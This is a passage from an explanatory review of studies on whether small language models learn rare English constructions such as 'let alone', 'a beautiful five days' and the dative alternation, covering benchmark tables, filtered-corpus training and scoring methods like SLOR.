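| Test | What the score measures | Score without any knowledge of the construction | GPT-BERT, 100 million words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal excess | Share of 288 sentences sorted correctly by the probability of "so" | 67 (calling every sentence causal excess) | 93.5 |
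| "Let alone" | Average probability of the hidden fixed word | Near 0 | About 94 |
| Comparative correlative | Share of comparatives such as "better" among the likeliest words for the open slot | Low | 99.7 |
| Noun "upon" noun, with phrases absent from its training text | Average probability of the hidden noun | Near 0 | 81.3 |
| Idioms | How often a word used figuratively has a higher probability than one used literally | 50 | 55 |

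GPT-BERT scores within five points of RoBERTa on causal excess, using a slightly larger set of sentences, some with awkward punctuation. This is a large part of the answer to the argument about data quantity, because causal excess was supposed to be too hard for even much larger models. GPT-BERT learned the distinction from about 1/300 as much text as RoBERTa, although its developers trained it on that text many times.

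The next table covers all eight models, with RoBERTa for comparison. The benchmark average combines the BabyLM Challenge's general tests of grammar, text comprehension and basic knowledge of the world.

| Model | Words of text | Parameters (millions) | Benchmark average | Comparative correlative | Unseen noun "upon" noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 119 | 75.7 | 99.7 | 81.3 |
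| LTG-BERT | 100 million | 99 | 64.0 | 96.5 | 65.7 |
| BERTtime Stories | 100 million | 98 | 63.1 | 93.8 | 42.8 |
| ELI5 | 100 million | 44 | 59.4 | 81.8 | 0.2 |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 30 | 70.4 | 96.4 | 17.7 |
| BERTtime Stories | 10 million | 24 | 61.0 | 77.1 | 29.7 |
| QE CL | 10 million | 43 | 58.8 | 49.1 | 0.5 |
| LTG-BERT | 10 million | 99 | 57.6 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| RoBERTa (large) | About 30 billion | 304 | not given | 99.9 | 94.4 |

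Models trained on the same number of words differ greatly in how much they learn. ELI5 trained on as much text as GPT-BERT but gave the missing noun a probability of 0.2%, so it learned almost nothing about the pattern. The two models differ in design, size, choice of text and number of passes through it, and the study was not set up to separate the effects of these differences.

Bunzeck, Duran and Zarrieß trained small models on German text with very different proportions of the constructions that make up whole utterances (*Do Construction Distributions Shape Formal Language Learning In German BabyLMs?*). The proportions had little effect on final accuracy. But these constructions are broad sentence patterns, whose frequency may matter much less than that of a particular rare phrase like "let alone".

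### "Let alone" and "much less"

"Much less" can be used like "let alone", as in "He has not been put on trial, much less found guilty". Rozner and colleagues found that GPT-BERT does better on "let alone", even though its training text contains "much less" 765 times and "let alone" only 439 times.

This is because most of those 765 examples are ordinary comparisons, such as "much less expensive", and only about 100 are instances of the construction. If the examples were spread evenly over 13 years, a child would meet this construction once every seven weeks and "let alone" once every 11 days. The ordinary comparisons may also get in the way. The model learns from them that "much less" usually comes before an adjective and compares two amounts, and it has to learn a separate use for the same two words. "Let" and "alone" rarely occur next to each other in any other sense.

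Counting how often a string of words appears can therefore greatly overstate a learner's evidence for a construction. The count can also understate that evidence if related patterns help the learner. For example, a model that has learned "let alone" might use it to interpret "much less", since both follow a negative statement and introduce something less likely.

### New nouns in an old pattern

The noun-preposition-noun test comes closest to measuring whether a model can use a construction in a new way. Of its 400 phrases, 264 are acceptable, and 219 of those never occur in GPT-BERT's training text. The score is the average of the probabilities the model gives the two nouns when each is hidden in turn. GPT-4, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote the sentences for the phrases, and the researcher who rated them did not see the models' scores.

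GPT-BERT scored 81 on the unseen phrases with "upon", 70 with "to", 57 with "after" and 55 with "by". RoBERTa scored higher on all four and ranked them in the same order. Linguists had previously described "upon" and "after" as the prepositions that combine most freely with new nouns, and "to" as more restricted. "Upon" fits that description, but "to" scored surprisingly well, higher than "after". Rozner and colleagues suggest this may be because they limited the test to simpler words that all the models share.

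The low scores for "after" may partly come from the method. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* reports that RoBERTa preferred "WWII", "1950" and "1945" to a second "automation" when filling the gap in "automation after ___". Those are reasonable guesses, since the visible words do not make it clear that the sentence contains the construction. When the first noun was missing instead, the model gave "automation" a probability of 98%. A low global affinity can therefore mean that the context is ambiguous, even when the model has learned the pattern.

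A model could also get some of its score by repeating whichever noun is nearby. If GPT-BERT did only that, its scores should be about the same for all four prepositions. They differ, so it must have learned something about which prepositions allow repetition. Some of its competence probably comes from storing whole phrases, because its average for acceptable "after" phrases is 62 when phrases from its training text are included and 57 when they are not. The researchers note that the phrases from the training text might instead be more natural in some way their ratings missed.

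GPT-BERT's advantage disappears when the training text is limited to 10 million words. At that size, GPT-BERT scored 18 on the unseen "upon" phrases, while BERTtime Stories scored 30 despite doing much worse on the general benchmarks. LTG-BERT's score rose from 0.3 to 66 when its training text increased from 10 million to 100 million words, with the same design and number of parameters.

### Comparatives and idioms

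The comparative correlative, as in "the more, the merrier", looks much easier to learn. The researchers hid one of the two comparatives, took the model's most likely words for the gap until their probabilities added up to 85%, and counted how many were comparatives. Even ELI5, which failed completely on "noun upon noun", scored 82. GPT-BERT scored 96 after training on only 10 million words.

Part of the difference is that this test requires only the right kind of word, while the "upon" test requires one particular noun. The shorter a model's list of words, the more certain its prediction was. To reach 80% of the probability, GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words needed about three words, RoBERTa needed between two and three, and ELI5 needed 186. ELI5 had learned that a comparative usually goes there, but it had learned little about which one. The scores of the weaker models may also be too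 high. The software that labels words as comparatives uses the whole sentence, so it may label a doubtful word a comparative because one would fit there.

Idioms were the hardest test. The researchers used sentences in which people had marked phrases as literal or figurative. "Nuts and bolts" is literal in a list of hardware and figurative when two friends like to "talk nuts and bolts". If a model has learned the idiom, it should give the idiom's words a higher probability in the figurative sentence. A score of 50 is chance, and 100 would mean that every figurative word had a higher probability than every literal one. RoBERTa scored 69, GPT-BERT scored 55, and some of the small models scored below 50.

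A score below chance means that the literal words were easier to predict, as expected for a model that has not learned the idioms. "Bolts" is easy to predict in a sentence about screws and steel, but hard to predict in a sentence about two friends talking without knowing the phrase. Most of these idioms probably appeared too rarely in the small models' training text to be learned. There is also much more to learn in a collection of idioms than in any single construction, because each idiom has to be learned separately.

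Even a model that knows the idioms could not score 100 on this test, so GPT-BERT's 55 is somewhat better than it looks. RoBERTa gave the words of "nuts and bolts" an average probability of 0.90 in figurative sentences and 0.84 in literal ones, because the phrase is common in both. For "turn someone's head", the probability was higher in literal sentences, 0.74 against 0.37, presumably because people write "she turned her head" far more often than they use the phrase figuratively.

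### Do constructions help with the rest of the language?

Among the eight models, those that did better on constructions also tended to do better on the general BabyLM tests. The correlation averaged 0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers describe this as a hint that learning constructions may help a model with other tasks.

This relationship does not come only from the two GPT-BERT models. Among the other six, only the three with the highest benchmark averages scored above 1 on unseen "upon" phrases, and they rank in the same order on both measures. The 10-million-word GPT-BERT is an exception because it has the second-best benchmark average of all eight models but scored poorly on those phrases.

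Eight models is a small sample, though, and a model that trains well tends to improve at everything. A better design or mixture of text would raise scores on both constructions and the benchmarks, even if learning constructions didn't help with the benchmarks. To test whether it does help, someone would have to stop a model from learning constructions, keep everything else the same and see whether its other scores fell.

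Models that learn constructions do not always learn general grammar either. *Mind the Gap* (2025) tested left-to-right models trained on 10 million and 100 million tokens from the BabyLM Challenge on sentences such as "What did the student make?". The models only partly learned to link "what" to the gap after "make". They often failed to extend the link from one type of sentence to another, and they did not fully respect the restrictions on where the gap can occur. The link involves no fixed phrase and can span many words, which may make it harder to learn than "let alone". The argument for an inborn grammar concerns patterns like this, so success on the constructions in the tables does not settle it.

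### Form or meaning?

Global affinity mainly tests form. A model can fill in "alone" after "let" without having learned what "let alone" implies. Small models get quite different results in experiments that test the meaning directly.

Form is most closely tied to meaning in the causal excess construction. The position of the obligatory "so" depends on which clause states the result, so a model that predicts "so" correctly in sentences with several "that" clauses must be sensitive to something that goes with the causal meaning. Drawing the causal inference takes more than this sensitivity, and larger models failed to do it when Zhou and colleagues prompted them.

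BERT seems to have learned something of the meaning of noun-preposition-noun phrases such as "face to face" and "day to day", as well as their form, but it learned from about 3 billion words, 30 times as many as GPT-BERT. In *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT*, Scivetti and Schneider (2025) trained classifiers on BERT's internal numbers for these phrases. The classifiers could tell the construction from look-alikes and tell its senses apart. They rejected the phrases when Scivetti and Schneider scrambled the word order, so they were not just responding to particular words.

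High affinity does not reliably show that a construction is present. In "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer", RoBERTa gives "hardware" a probability of 0.92, mostly because of "hammer". That reflects knowledge about shops more than knowledge of any grammatical pattern. Affinity can also be low when a construction is present. In "My favorite band is Green Day", either half of the name gets a high probability when hidden, but the probability is low if the sentence does not mention a band. Local affinity can vanish if the sentence mentions both a band and a concert, because either word is enough to suggest the name and hiding one of them barely changes the prediction. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* therefore concludes that affinity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a construction. Affinity is hard to interpret unless a researcher already knows which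 word the construction fixes.

### Constructions that speakers do not have

A second criticism applies to nearly all work of this kind. Researchers start with constructions that linguists already believe in and check whether a model has learned them, but they rarely check whether it has also learned patterns that no speaker would recognise. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, Dunn and Eida (2025) looked for such false positives and reported that two common testing methods would have confirmed constructions that do not exist.

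Researchers collected 100 examples of each of five ordinary sentence patterns, including passives and sentences with two objects. Linguists judge each set to contain a single construction. The researchers then tried to make models split each set in two.

In the first experiment, Dunn and Eida prompted GPT-4 with invented names that sound like linguistic terms, such as the "Pristine Exemplar construction". Each prompt gave a name and one example sentence, and asked GPT-4 to pick the three sentences from a list of six that were instances of the same construction. All six came from the same set, so there was no correct way to choose three, but GPT-4 almost always chose three. Its choices were also consistent, which a linguist who believed in the invented construction would have taken as confirmation that it was real. Whatever the name and the example, GPT-4 put the same pairs of sentences together,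 or kept them apart, between 90% and 95% of the time.

Some of that consistency may come from the way they counted. They drew the six sentences for each question at random from a set of 100, so any particular pair would come up together only about once in 330 questions, and a pair that comes up only once counts as consistent by definition. But GPT-4 still sorted sentences into a category that does not exist, which is a problem for studies that rely on asking a model about constructions by name.

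In the second experiment, Dunn and Eida averaged the internal numbers of Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, over each sentence. A classifier trained on these averages told the five real constructions apart with scores between 0.88 and 0.93, where 1 is perfect. They then had a clustering program divide each set of 100 sentences into two groups, and trained a classifier to tell the groups apart. It scored higher, between 0.94 and 0.99, even though the groups made no linguistic sense. For example, "You can change the color of a control" was in one group and a similar sentence about changing a layout was in the other.

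This is weak evidence that Pythia has learned extra constructions. The clustering program divides sentences by the largest differences in the model's numbers, so a classifier that looks at the same numbers is almost bound to find the same division. The groups could reflect topic, style or something else. Dunn and Eida repeated the test after trying to remove the effect of vocabulary and got similar scores, but the test is still circular. Their broader warning still holds, because if a classifier can score 0.99 on an arbitrary division, a high score cannot show that a division is grammatical.

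The affinity tests are less prone to this problem because the researchers predicted in advance that "so" would be required in one pattern and optional in two others that look the same. RoBERTa could have failed by giving "so" a high probability in all three, but it did not. Any English speaker can also check where "so" is required by leaving it out. The attempt to separate "happy" sentences from "certain" ones is an exception, because the researchers looked at the data before choosing the measurements that differed most. This is close to what Dunn and Eida did deliberately.

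Affinity tests still cannot measure how many patterns a model has learned by mistake. Dunn and Eida imagine a speaker who knows 10,000 constructions and a model that has learned 9,000 of them plus 20,000 that do not exist. That model would score 90% on a test of only real constructions, although adults would quickly notice the mistakes of a child who had learned English that way.

The noun-preposition-noun results offer a little evidence on whether models extend a construction too far, because they include phrases that the rater found less than acceptable. The published averages imply that GPT-BERT gave the missing noun a probability of about 47% in those phrases with "upon", compared with 84% in the acceptable ones. RoBERTa's figures were about 72% and 95%, so the model with 300 times as much text was, if anything, more likely to extend the pattern too far. However, the test sentences already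 contained the odd phrases, and a model may fill the gap in "pen upon ___" with "pen" because nothing else fits better.

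## Can a model learn a rare construction it has never seen?

Language models can learn a good deal about a construction without seeing an example of it. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald trained small models on about 100 million words of text after removing all the phrases like "a beautiful five days" that they could find. The models still picked the correct phrase over four garbled versions 47% of the time, compared with about 70% for models whose training text included such phrases. GPT-BERT also succeeded with new nouns in "noun upon noun", but that test was easier because its training text contained the same pattern with other nouns.

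### What is odd about "a beautiful five days"

English normally puts the number before the adjective, as in "five beautiful days". Caitlin Keenan points out in *'A Pleasant Three Days in Philadelphia'* (2013) that "a" normally cannot occur with a number or a plural noun, but must occur with both in the title phrase. The adjective is also necessary, since "a five days" is ungrammatical. Dalrymple and King (2019), in *An amazing four doctoral dissertations*, give an exception in which a clause after the noun replaces the adjective: "it was a four days that we will all look back on".

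The adjective in this construction has to describe either the group as a whole, as in "a lucky three students", or the number, as in "a mere two pages". "A blue six pencils" is unacceptable because "blue" can only describe each pencil.

The verb can be singular or plural. Dalrymple and King found "A cool 68 degrees is thought to be the most conducive to sound slumber" in a collection of American English, but "a lucky three students" always takes a plural verb. The same is true without "a" and the adjective. People say "Two feet is a great height", treating an amount as one thing, but not "Three students was awarded prizes". So a learner who has never seen "a beautiful five days" could still learn part of its grammar from other English sentences.

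Large models handle phrases like "a beautiful five days" well. In *A Discerning Several Thousand Judgments*, Mahowald (2023) had GPT-3 label sentences as good or bad. Both GPT-3 and human raters rated the phrase as acceptable as the ordinary "five beautiful days", and garbled versions much lower. But GPT-3's training text may have contained many examples of the construction.

### Taking a construction out of the text

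Filtered training means training a model from scratch on text from which researchers have removed or altered chosen sentences. It separates two kinds of evidence. Direct evidence for a construction consists of examples of the construction itself, and indirect evidence consists of examples of related patterns. If a model learns the construction after all the direct evidence has gone, it must have used indirect evidence. Misra and Mahowald went through these steps with the 2023 version of the BabyLM corpus:

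1. Find every phrase like "a beautiful five days" in the corpus.
2. Remove the sentences that contain them.
3. Add extra copies of other sentences until the text has as many tokens as before.
4. Train new models on the result and compare them with models trained on the original text.

Finding the phrases was laborious because the corpus has 11.5 million utterances. The researchers used software to label each word's part of speech, then searched for "a" or "an" followed by an adjective, a number and a plural noun. To see how many phrases this pattern missed, they ran a much looser search and read a sample of its results by hand. The first sample of 3,000 sentences contained 49 examples, of which the pattern had found 29. They revised the pattern twice to allow for phrases such as "a record-high 60 miles per hour". The final version found 17 of the 18 examples in a new sample and missed one,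 in which the writer had typed "pound" for "pounds".

This pattern matched 2,448 phrases in the whole corpus, about one in every 4,700 utterances. The count includes phrases such as "a great many days", because some linguists treat "many", "few" and "dozen" as numbers in this construction. By this broad definition, the construction isn't very rare. It is more than five times as common as "let alone" was in GPT-BERT's training text. A child who heard 2,448 examples spread evenly over 13 years would hear one about every two days.

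Without the extra copies in step 3, a model trained on the filtered text might do worse just because it had less text to learn from. Chance differences at the start of training can also affect what a model learns, so the researchers trained three models on each version of the text, each from a different random starting point, and averaged the results.

The models predict text from left to right, have 97 million parameters and made up to 20 passes through the training text. Including trial runs to find a good training speed, the study required training 114 models for about 21 hours each. This would take one graphics processor about 100 days, which is why researchers mostly apply the method to small models.

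### Scoring a phrase

The test sentences came from Mahowald, who made 12,960 of them by putting adjectives, numbers and nouns into frames such as "The family spent ___ in London". A group of 190 people had rated 3,420 of these from 1 to 10. Misra and Mahowald kept the sentences that scored above 7 and dropped four whose phrases occurred in the training text, which left 2,027. Each phrase comes with four corrupted versions:

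- "a five beautiful days" (adjective and number swapped)
- "beautiful five days" (no article)
- "a five days" (no adjective)
- "a beautiful days" (no number)

A model passes an item only if it scores the correct phrase above all four. The raw probability would be a poor score, because it depends on how common the words are and on how many there are. The researchers used the syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, which corrects for both:

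SLOR = (1 / number of tokens) × log [ P(phrase, given the words before it) / P(phrase, from word frequencies alone) ]

The top probability comes from the model. The bottom one is the product of the tokens' frequencies in the training text, which ignores word order. SLOR is therefore an average over tokens of how much more probable each one is in context than its frequency alone would suggest.

Suppose that in "The family spent a beautiful five days", the context makes "a" 5 times as probable as its frequency suggests, "beautiful" 10 times, "five" 10 times and "days" 1,000 times. The logarithms (base 10) are 0.7, 1, 1 and 3, so the SLOR is 5.7 divided by 4, or about 1.4. For "a five beautiful days", suppose the factors, in word order, are 5, 1, 2 and 200. The SLOR is then about 0.8, so the model has made the right choice by scoring the grammatical phrase higher.

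The correction for word frequency is especially useful when the training text has been filtered. If researchers remove half a million phrases with adjectives, a model will assign adjectives a lower probability everywhere, and its raw probability for "a beautiful five days" may fall for that reason alone. Misra and Mahowald recalculated the word frequencies for each version of the text so that SLOR would correct for this.

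SLOR also has weaknesses. It became popular after Jey Han Lau and colleagues compared several scores with human ratings in 2017, but they used simpler models. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that a different score, which adjusts for length, suits some later models better. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?* (2024), Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues found that SLOR corrects too much for both length and word frequency. Letting the size of each correction vary with the model improved the match with human ratings by up to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

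Correcting too much for length penalises short phrases. Three of the four corrupted versions are a word shorter than the correct phrase, so SLOR may make the models look slightly better than they are. Correcting too much for frequency favours the version without the common word "a" but penalises the version without the adjective. These errors should be similar for models trained with and without the construction, so the difference between their scores is more reliable than either score alone.

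### What the models learned

The table shows how often each model scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions.

| Model | Training text | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Small models | 100 million words, construction left in | About 70% |
| Small models | The same, construction removed | 47% |
| 2-gram and 4-gram models | 100 million words, construction left in | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | Web text | 78% |
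| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion tokens | 83% |

The small models came within 13 points of Llama 2, which trained on about 20,000 times as much text. The 2-gram and 4-gram models simply count sequences of up to two or four words, and they failed every item, so counts of short word sequences don't explain the small models' success. (The scores for GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 come from plain log probabilities, since Misra and Mahowald did not have the word frequencies for their training texts.)

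The researchers put chance at 6.25%, because a model that guessed would win each of the four comparisons half the time, and (½)⁴ is 1/16. This assumes that the comparisons are independent, but all four involve the same correct phrase, so if that phrase happens to get a high score, it is likely to win all of them. A model that scored the five versions at random would rank the correct one highest one time in five, so 20% is a fairer figure for chance. The result of 47% is still more than twice that.

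Requiring four wins also makes the effect of the removal look larger than it would on an ordinary test with pairs of sentences. If the four comparisons were independent, 70% would correspond to winning about 91% of single comparisons, and 47% to about 83%. By that rough conversion, removing every known example lowered the models' accuracy on single comparisons by about nine points.

People dislike the construction with adjectives such as "round" and "tall", which describe individuals rather than groups. When the noun referred to people, the models also gave phrases with such adjectives lower scores, whether or not they had seen the construction in training. But the lower scores may not reflect knowledge of the construction, since "round soldiers" is improbable in any phrase.

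### Replacing the phrase with an invented one

A model of this kind might learn any word order just as easily. To find out, Misra and Mahowald reordered the words in the 2,448 phrases in ways that English does not allow. They trained one set of models on phrases like "a five beautiful days" and another on phrases like "five beautiful a days". They then tested each invented order against its own four corrupted versions.

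Models trained on 2,448 examples of the invented order "five beautiful a days" scored 37% on it, while other models scored 47% on the real phrase without seeing any examples of it. The models trained on the invented order also scored higher on the real phrase, at about 43%. Misra and Mahowald conclude that other sentences in the corpus help a model learn the real phrase.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test is harder for the invented orders. Taking "a" out of "five beautiful a days" leaves "five beautiful days", which is ordinary English. To pass, a model has to score a strange order that it saw 2,448 times above an ordinary one that it saw far more often. The real phrase doesn't have this problem, because none of its corrupted versions is the usual way of saying the same thing. The harder test probably explains some of the 10-point difference.

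### Did some examples slip through?

The removal cannot have been perfect, so the models that scored 47% may have seen a few real examples. Misra and Mahowald estimated that their search had missed at most 300, and they tested whether that many could matter. They took the original corpus and changed 300 of the 2,448 phrases into one of the invented orders. This "polluted" corpus imitates the result of trying to remove the invented order and missing 300 cases. If 300 stray examples can teach a model a word order, the models should have got better at the invented order and worse at the real one. Their scores hardly changed with either invented order.

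The check is useful but inconclusive, because a small number of examples might teach a model much more when the rest of the language supports them. Three hundred examples of "five beautiful a days" conflict with everything else the model learns about English, while 300 leftover examples of "a beautiful five days" would fit well with phrases such as "a few days".

The search could also have missed more than the limit of 300 phrases. The researchers based that limit on finding 17 of 18 examples, but a search that caught only 85% would do that well more than one time in five, and it would have missed about 430 phrases. Even so, the missed phrases are unlikely to explain most of the result. If every example taught the models equally, 300 of them would account for only about three of the 23 points that separate the two groups, although the first few examples may well teach more than later ones.

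### Which patterns helped?

If the models learned the construction from other patterns, removing those patterns should make it harder to learn. The second experiment tested four candidate patterns. The table gives the number of examples of each in the corpus, along with the 2,448 examples of the construction itself.

| Pattern | Example | Number in the corpus | How it might help |
|---|---|---|---|
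| "The" or a similar word, adjective, number, noun | the beautiful five days | 15,781 | "A" often appears where "the" does |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" and a plural noun | a few days | 55,373 | "A" can go with a plural amount |
| The previous pattern, plus amounts with a singular verb | five miles is a long way | 62,744 | A plural amount can count as one thing |
| Adjectives after "a", beyond the number needed to match numbers after "a" | a beautiful day | 571,874 | "A beautiful" is a much more familiar start than "a five" |

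Adjectives follow "a" or "an" 613,985 times in the corpus, while numbers follow them only 42,111 times. For the last pattern, Misra and Mahowald therefore removed enough of the adjective cases to make the two equally common. As a control, they removed an equal amount of other text at random, leaving all four patterns intact.

The researchers removed each pattern in turn, both from the full corpus and from the corpus that already lacked the construction. They then compared the average SLOR that the models gave to the correct phrases. In the corpus without the construction, the removals had these effects:

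- Removing "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference.
- Removing "a few days" and similar phrases lowered the score substantially.
- Removing these together with "five miles is a long way" also lowered it substantially. Removing patterns that treat amounts as singular made unseen examples of the construction 36.5% less likely on average.
- Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" had an effect among the largest too.
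- Removing random text did less damage than any of the last three removals.

The first result is surprising because "the beautiful five days" shares three of its four words with the target, in the same order. It suggests that the models gained little from seeing an adjective before a number, and instead needed evidence that "a" can go with a plural amount. A child would get plenty of such evidence, since 55,373 examples over 13 years is about 12 a day.

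The removals based on "a few days" are the best evidence for generalisation. They had no similar effect on the 4-gram models, so the benefit doesn't come from counts of short word sequences. Balancing adjectives and numbers lowered the 4-gram models' scores as well, so that part of the models' success may depend on the fairly shallow fact that "a beautiful" is a common way to begin a phrase.

Removing the other patterns mattered much less when the corpus still contained the construction, although taking out the singular amounts lowered the scores somewhat. Models seem to depend mainly on direct examples if they have them, and otherwise on related patterns.

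One weakness of the second experiment is that it measured only the score of the correct phrase, not whether that phrase still scored higher than its corrupted versions. A model trained without "a few days" might give lower scores to every phrase that joins "a" to a plural noun, including "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The correct phrase would then score lower even if the model were no worse at telling it from the wrong ones.

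### Variety in the open slots

In their third experiment, Misra and Mahowald tested which examples of the construction are most useful. They divided the 2,448 phrases into two halves. One half contained phrases whose words recurred often in the construction, such as "great many things", which appeared 42 times. The other contained phrases with rarer words in the open slots, such as "impressive 30 appearances" and "massive 108 years", which each appeared once. They trained models on a corpus that included only one of the halves, then repeated the split and training for the adjective, the number and the noun separately.

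Models trained on either half gave new examples higher scores than models that had seen none, and lower scores than models that had seen all 2,448. Models learned more from the more varied half, though both halves had the same number of examples. This was true whether variety was measured across all three slots together, in the adjectives or in the nouns. Variety in the numerals made little difference, perhaps because speakers can swap one numeral for another so easily that a model needs little evidence to learn this.

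The result matches research on people, including work by Laura Suttle and Adele Goldberg (2011) on how speakers extend new constructions. It also makes sense for any learner, because hearing "a great many things" 42 times is a good reason to remember the phrase but little reason to think that other adjectives are possible. A learner who has heard "a staggering", "a measly" and "a career-high" with various numbers can infer that others would work too.

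The halves also differed in ways other than variety. "Great" appeared 355 times among the repetitive adjectives, largely in phrases like "a great many", which are close to fixed expressions. "Staggering" and "measly" appear in both the varied half and the test sentences. The models may have learned more from the varied half partly because it was more like the test.

### Filtering other patterns

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied filtered training to 15 patterns from BLiMP, using Wikipedia text. For example, they removed every sentence whose subject contains a phrase like "of lights" and tested whether models still preferred "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model could learn this from sentences such as "I bought a sketch of lights" and the general rule that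 verbs agree with their subjects. Transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, lost about 8 points on this pattern, while LSTMs, an older design, lost about 23. Across all 15 patterns the average loss was 4.6 points for transformers and 5.4 for LSTMs, so models can learn patterns other than "a beautiful five days" from indirect evidence.

Indirect evidence helps much less with some of the patterns that linguists cite as evidence for an inborn grammar. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) removed direct evidence for four of these patterns from texts of 10 to 50 million words, most of it speech. Transformers trained on 10 million words still scored above the 50% expected from guessing on all four, and putting the examples back had no consistent effect. But on questions like "Will the man who did read the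 book leave?", they scored only 56% at 10 million words and 54% at 50 million. A model can score above chance while knowing much less than a five-year-old does.

For both of their experiments on indirect and direct evidence, Misra and Mahowald had to decide in advance which sentences might matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead estimated how much a model's preference for grammatical sentences would change if each training sentence were given slightly more weight. After setting aside direct examples, they removed the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences (about 2.5% of the text) and retrained the model.

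They did this for the same 15 patterns that Patil and colleagues had filtered. In every case, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences often shared part of the tested pattern's structure. For instance, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" helped models choose between "themselves" and "itself" in much more complicated sentences.

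The largest losses tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned, so some of these losses may reflect fragile guesses more than knowledge of grammar. Dai and colleagues also used Wikipedia, so their results don't show whether speech to children contains the same kinds of help. Nobody has yet published such a search for "a beautiful five days". It could reveal useful sentences that Misra and Mahowald did not think of.

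### What kind of generalisation is it?

Misra and Mahowald describe their result as an existence proof. It shows that at least one general learner, with no grammar built in, can come to favour a rare construction over garbled versions of it without seeing direct examples of it. So when a person accepts a phrase they have probably never heard, that alone does not prove they were born with grammatical knowledge. The result does not show that people learn the construction the way the models do, or that every rare construction has more common relatives to learn from.

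Misra and Mahowald's findings do not decide between theories of grammar. Construction grammarians can say that speakers store "a beautiful five days" as a pattern of its own, connected to "a few days" and to other patterns that share some of its properties. A linguist in the generative tradition can say that the phrase is derived from structure English already has. Keenan, for example, relates it to phrases like "a herd of elephants" and proposes some extra structure that speakers don't pronounce, so that "a pleasant three days" resembles "a pleasant period of three days". On that view, a learner who knew the underlying structure would need few examples or none. Both accounts predict that removing related patterns from the training text should make the phrase harder to learn, and Misra and Mahowald say their findings fit either.

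The drop from 70% to 47% means that the models learned some of what they knew about the phrase from its own examples, not just from the rest of English. Construction grammarians would expect this, because they define constructions partly by what speakers cannot work out from other patterns. A generative linguist could reply that the examples only made the models more confident about a structure they had already partly learned.

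All of this evidence concerns only the form of one English construction. The test measures whether a model prefers "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days", and a model could pass it without treating the days as a single stretch of time that was beautiful as a whole. Researchers have since applied filtered training to much more common patterns, such as "She gave him a book", and *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) combined this method with SLOR to test both the form and the meaning of "let alone".

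## Does a common construction have to be learned from its own examples?

A language model can learn some of the word-order preferences in sentences like "She gave him a book" even when almost all such sentences are removed from its training text. In *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences* (Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025), small models trained on such text still preferred to put short phrases before long ones, as people do. The preference was a little under a third as strong as in models trained with the construction included. So most of the effect depended on examples of the construction itself, even though the rest of English also tends to put short phrases first.

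### How people choose between the two forms

English speakers can describe a gift with the double-object form, "She gave him a book", or the prepositional form, "She gave a book to him". Linguists call this choice the dative alternation, and they call sentences of either form datives. With a verb like "give", the choice often depends on the length of the phrases. Most people would say "She gave it to the man who lives next door" rather than "She gave the man who lives next door it", which makes the listener wait for a short word at the end.

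People also tend to mention living things before objects, which favours "She gave the dog a bone". *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a 2007 model of the choice with about ten factors, including whether a phrase is a pronoun and whether the listener already knows about the thing it names.

The dative alternation is a good test because its tendencies, such as putting short phrases first, appear throughout English. A model could learn to put short phrases first from the datives in its training text, or it could learn a general pattern from other sentences and apply it to datives.

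### What models learn from ordinary text

Yao and colleagues used the 2023 BabyLM corpus without its educational video subtitles, which left about 88 million words. Their unaltered version contained 66,822 examples of each form, about 134,000 in all. If a child heard that many over 13 years, it would come to 28 a day. The models predict text from left to right and have 110 million parameters, and the researchers trained three on each version of the text. They measured a model's preference by comparing the two forms of the same sentence:

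preference = log P(double-object form) / its length − log P(prepositional form) / its length

A positive score favours the double-object form. The division by length compensates for the extra "to" or "for" in the other form.

The researchers compared these preferences with a 2020 collection of human ratings. Averaged by verb, the model's preferences correlated with the ratings at 0.50 across 155 verbs. The correlation was 0.59 for the smallest GPT-2, which was trained on far more text.

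For the main test, they took 1,000 sentences of each form from text that the models had not seen, and constructed the other form of each. They then used regression to estimate how much a model's preference between the two forms depended on the length of the recipient phrase relative to the thing given (on a logarithmic scale) and on whether the recipient was more animate than the thing given. A negative length effect means that the model puts short phrases first, and a positive animacy effect means that it puts living things first.

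| Training text | Length effect | Animacy effect |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −0.174 | 0.065 |
| Every dative in both forms | −0.081 | 0.032 |
| Every dative in the opposite form | −0.012 | −0.036 |
| Datives removed | −0.048 | −0.007 |
| All verbs with two following phrases removed | −0.056 | −0.035 |
| The same, reordered with short phrases first | −0.064 | 0.004 |
| The same, reordered at random | −0.017 | 0.007 |
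| The same, reordered with long phrases first | 0.010 | 0.068 |
| The same, long phrases first and verbs last | 0.055 | 0.004 |

The length effect in the unaltered model is large. Assuming natural logarithms, the score is 0.24 higher when the recipient phrase is a quarter as long as the phrase for the thing given than when the two are equally long. In a ten-word sentence, that raises the probability of the double-object form relative to the other form about tenfold.

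The animacy effect was not statistically significant in the unaltered model (p = 0.11) or in any of the others. The sentences may have been a weak test because about 83% of the recipients were living things, which left little variation to measure. A second regression that pooled all the models did find a significant effect (0.091) in the unaltered model. The effect also differed between verbs. Models favoured "write me a letter" over "write a letter to me", but "leave it to me" over "leave me it". The altered texts therefore provide much more evidence about length than about animacy.

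### Changing the datives

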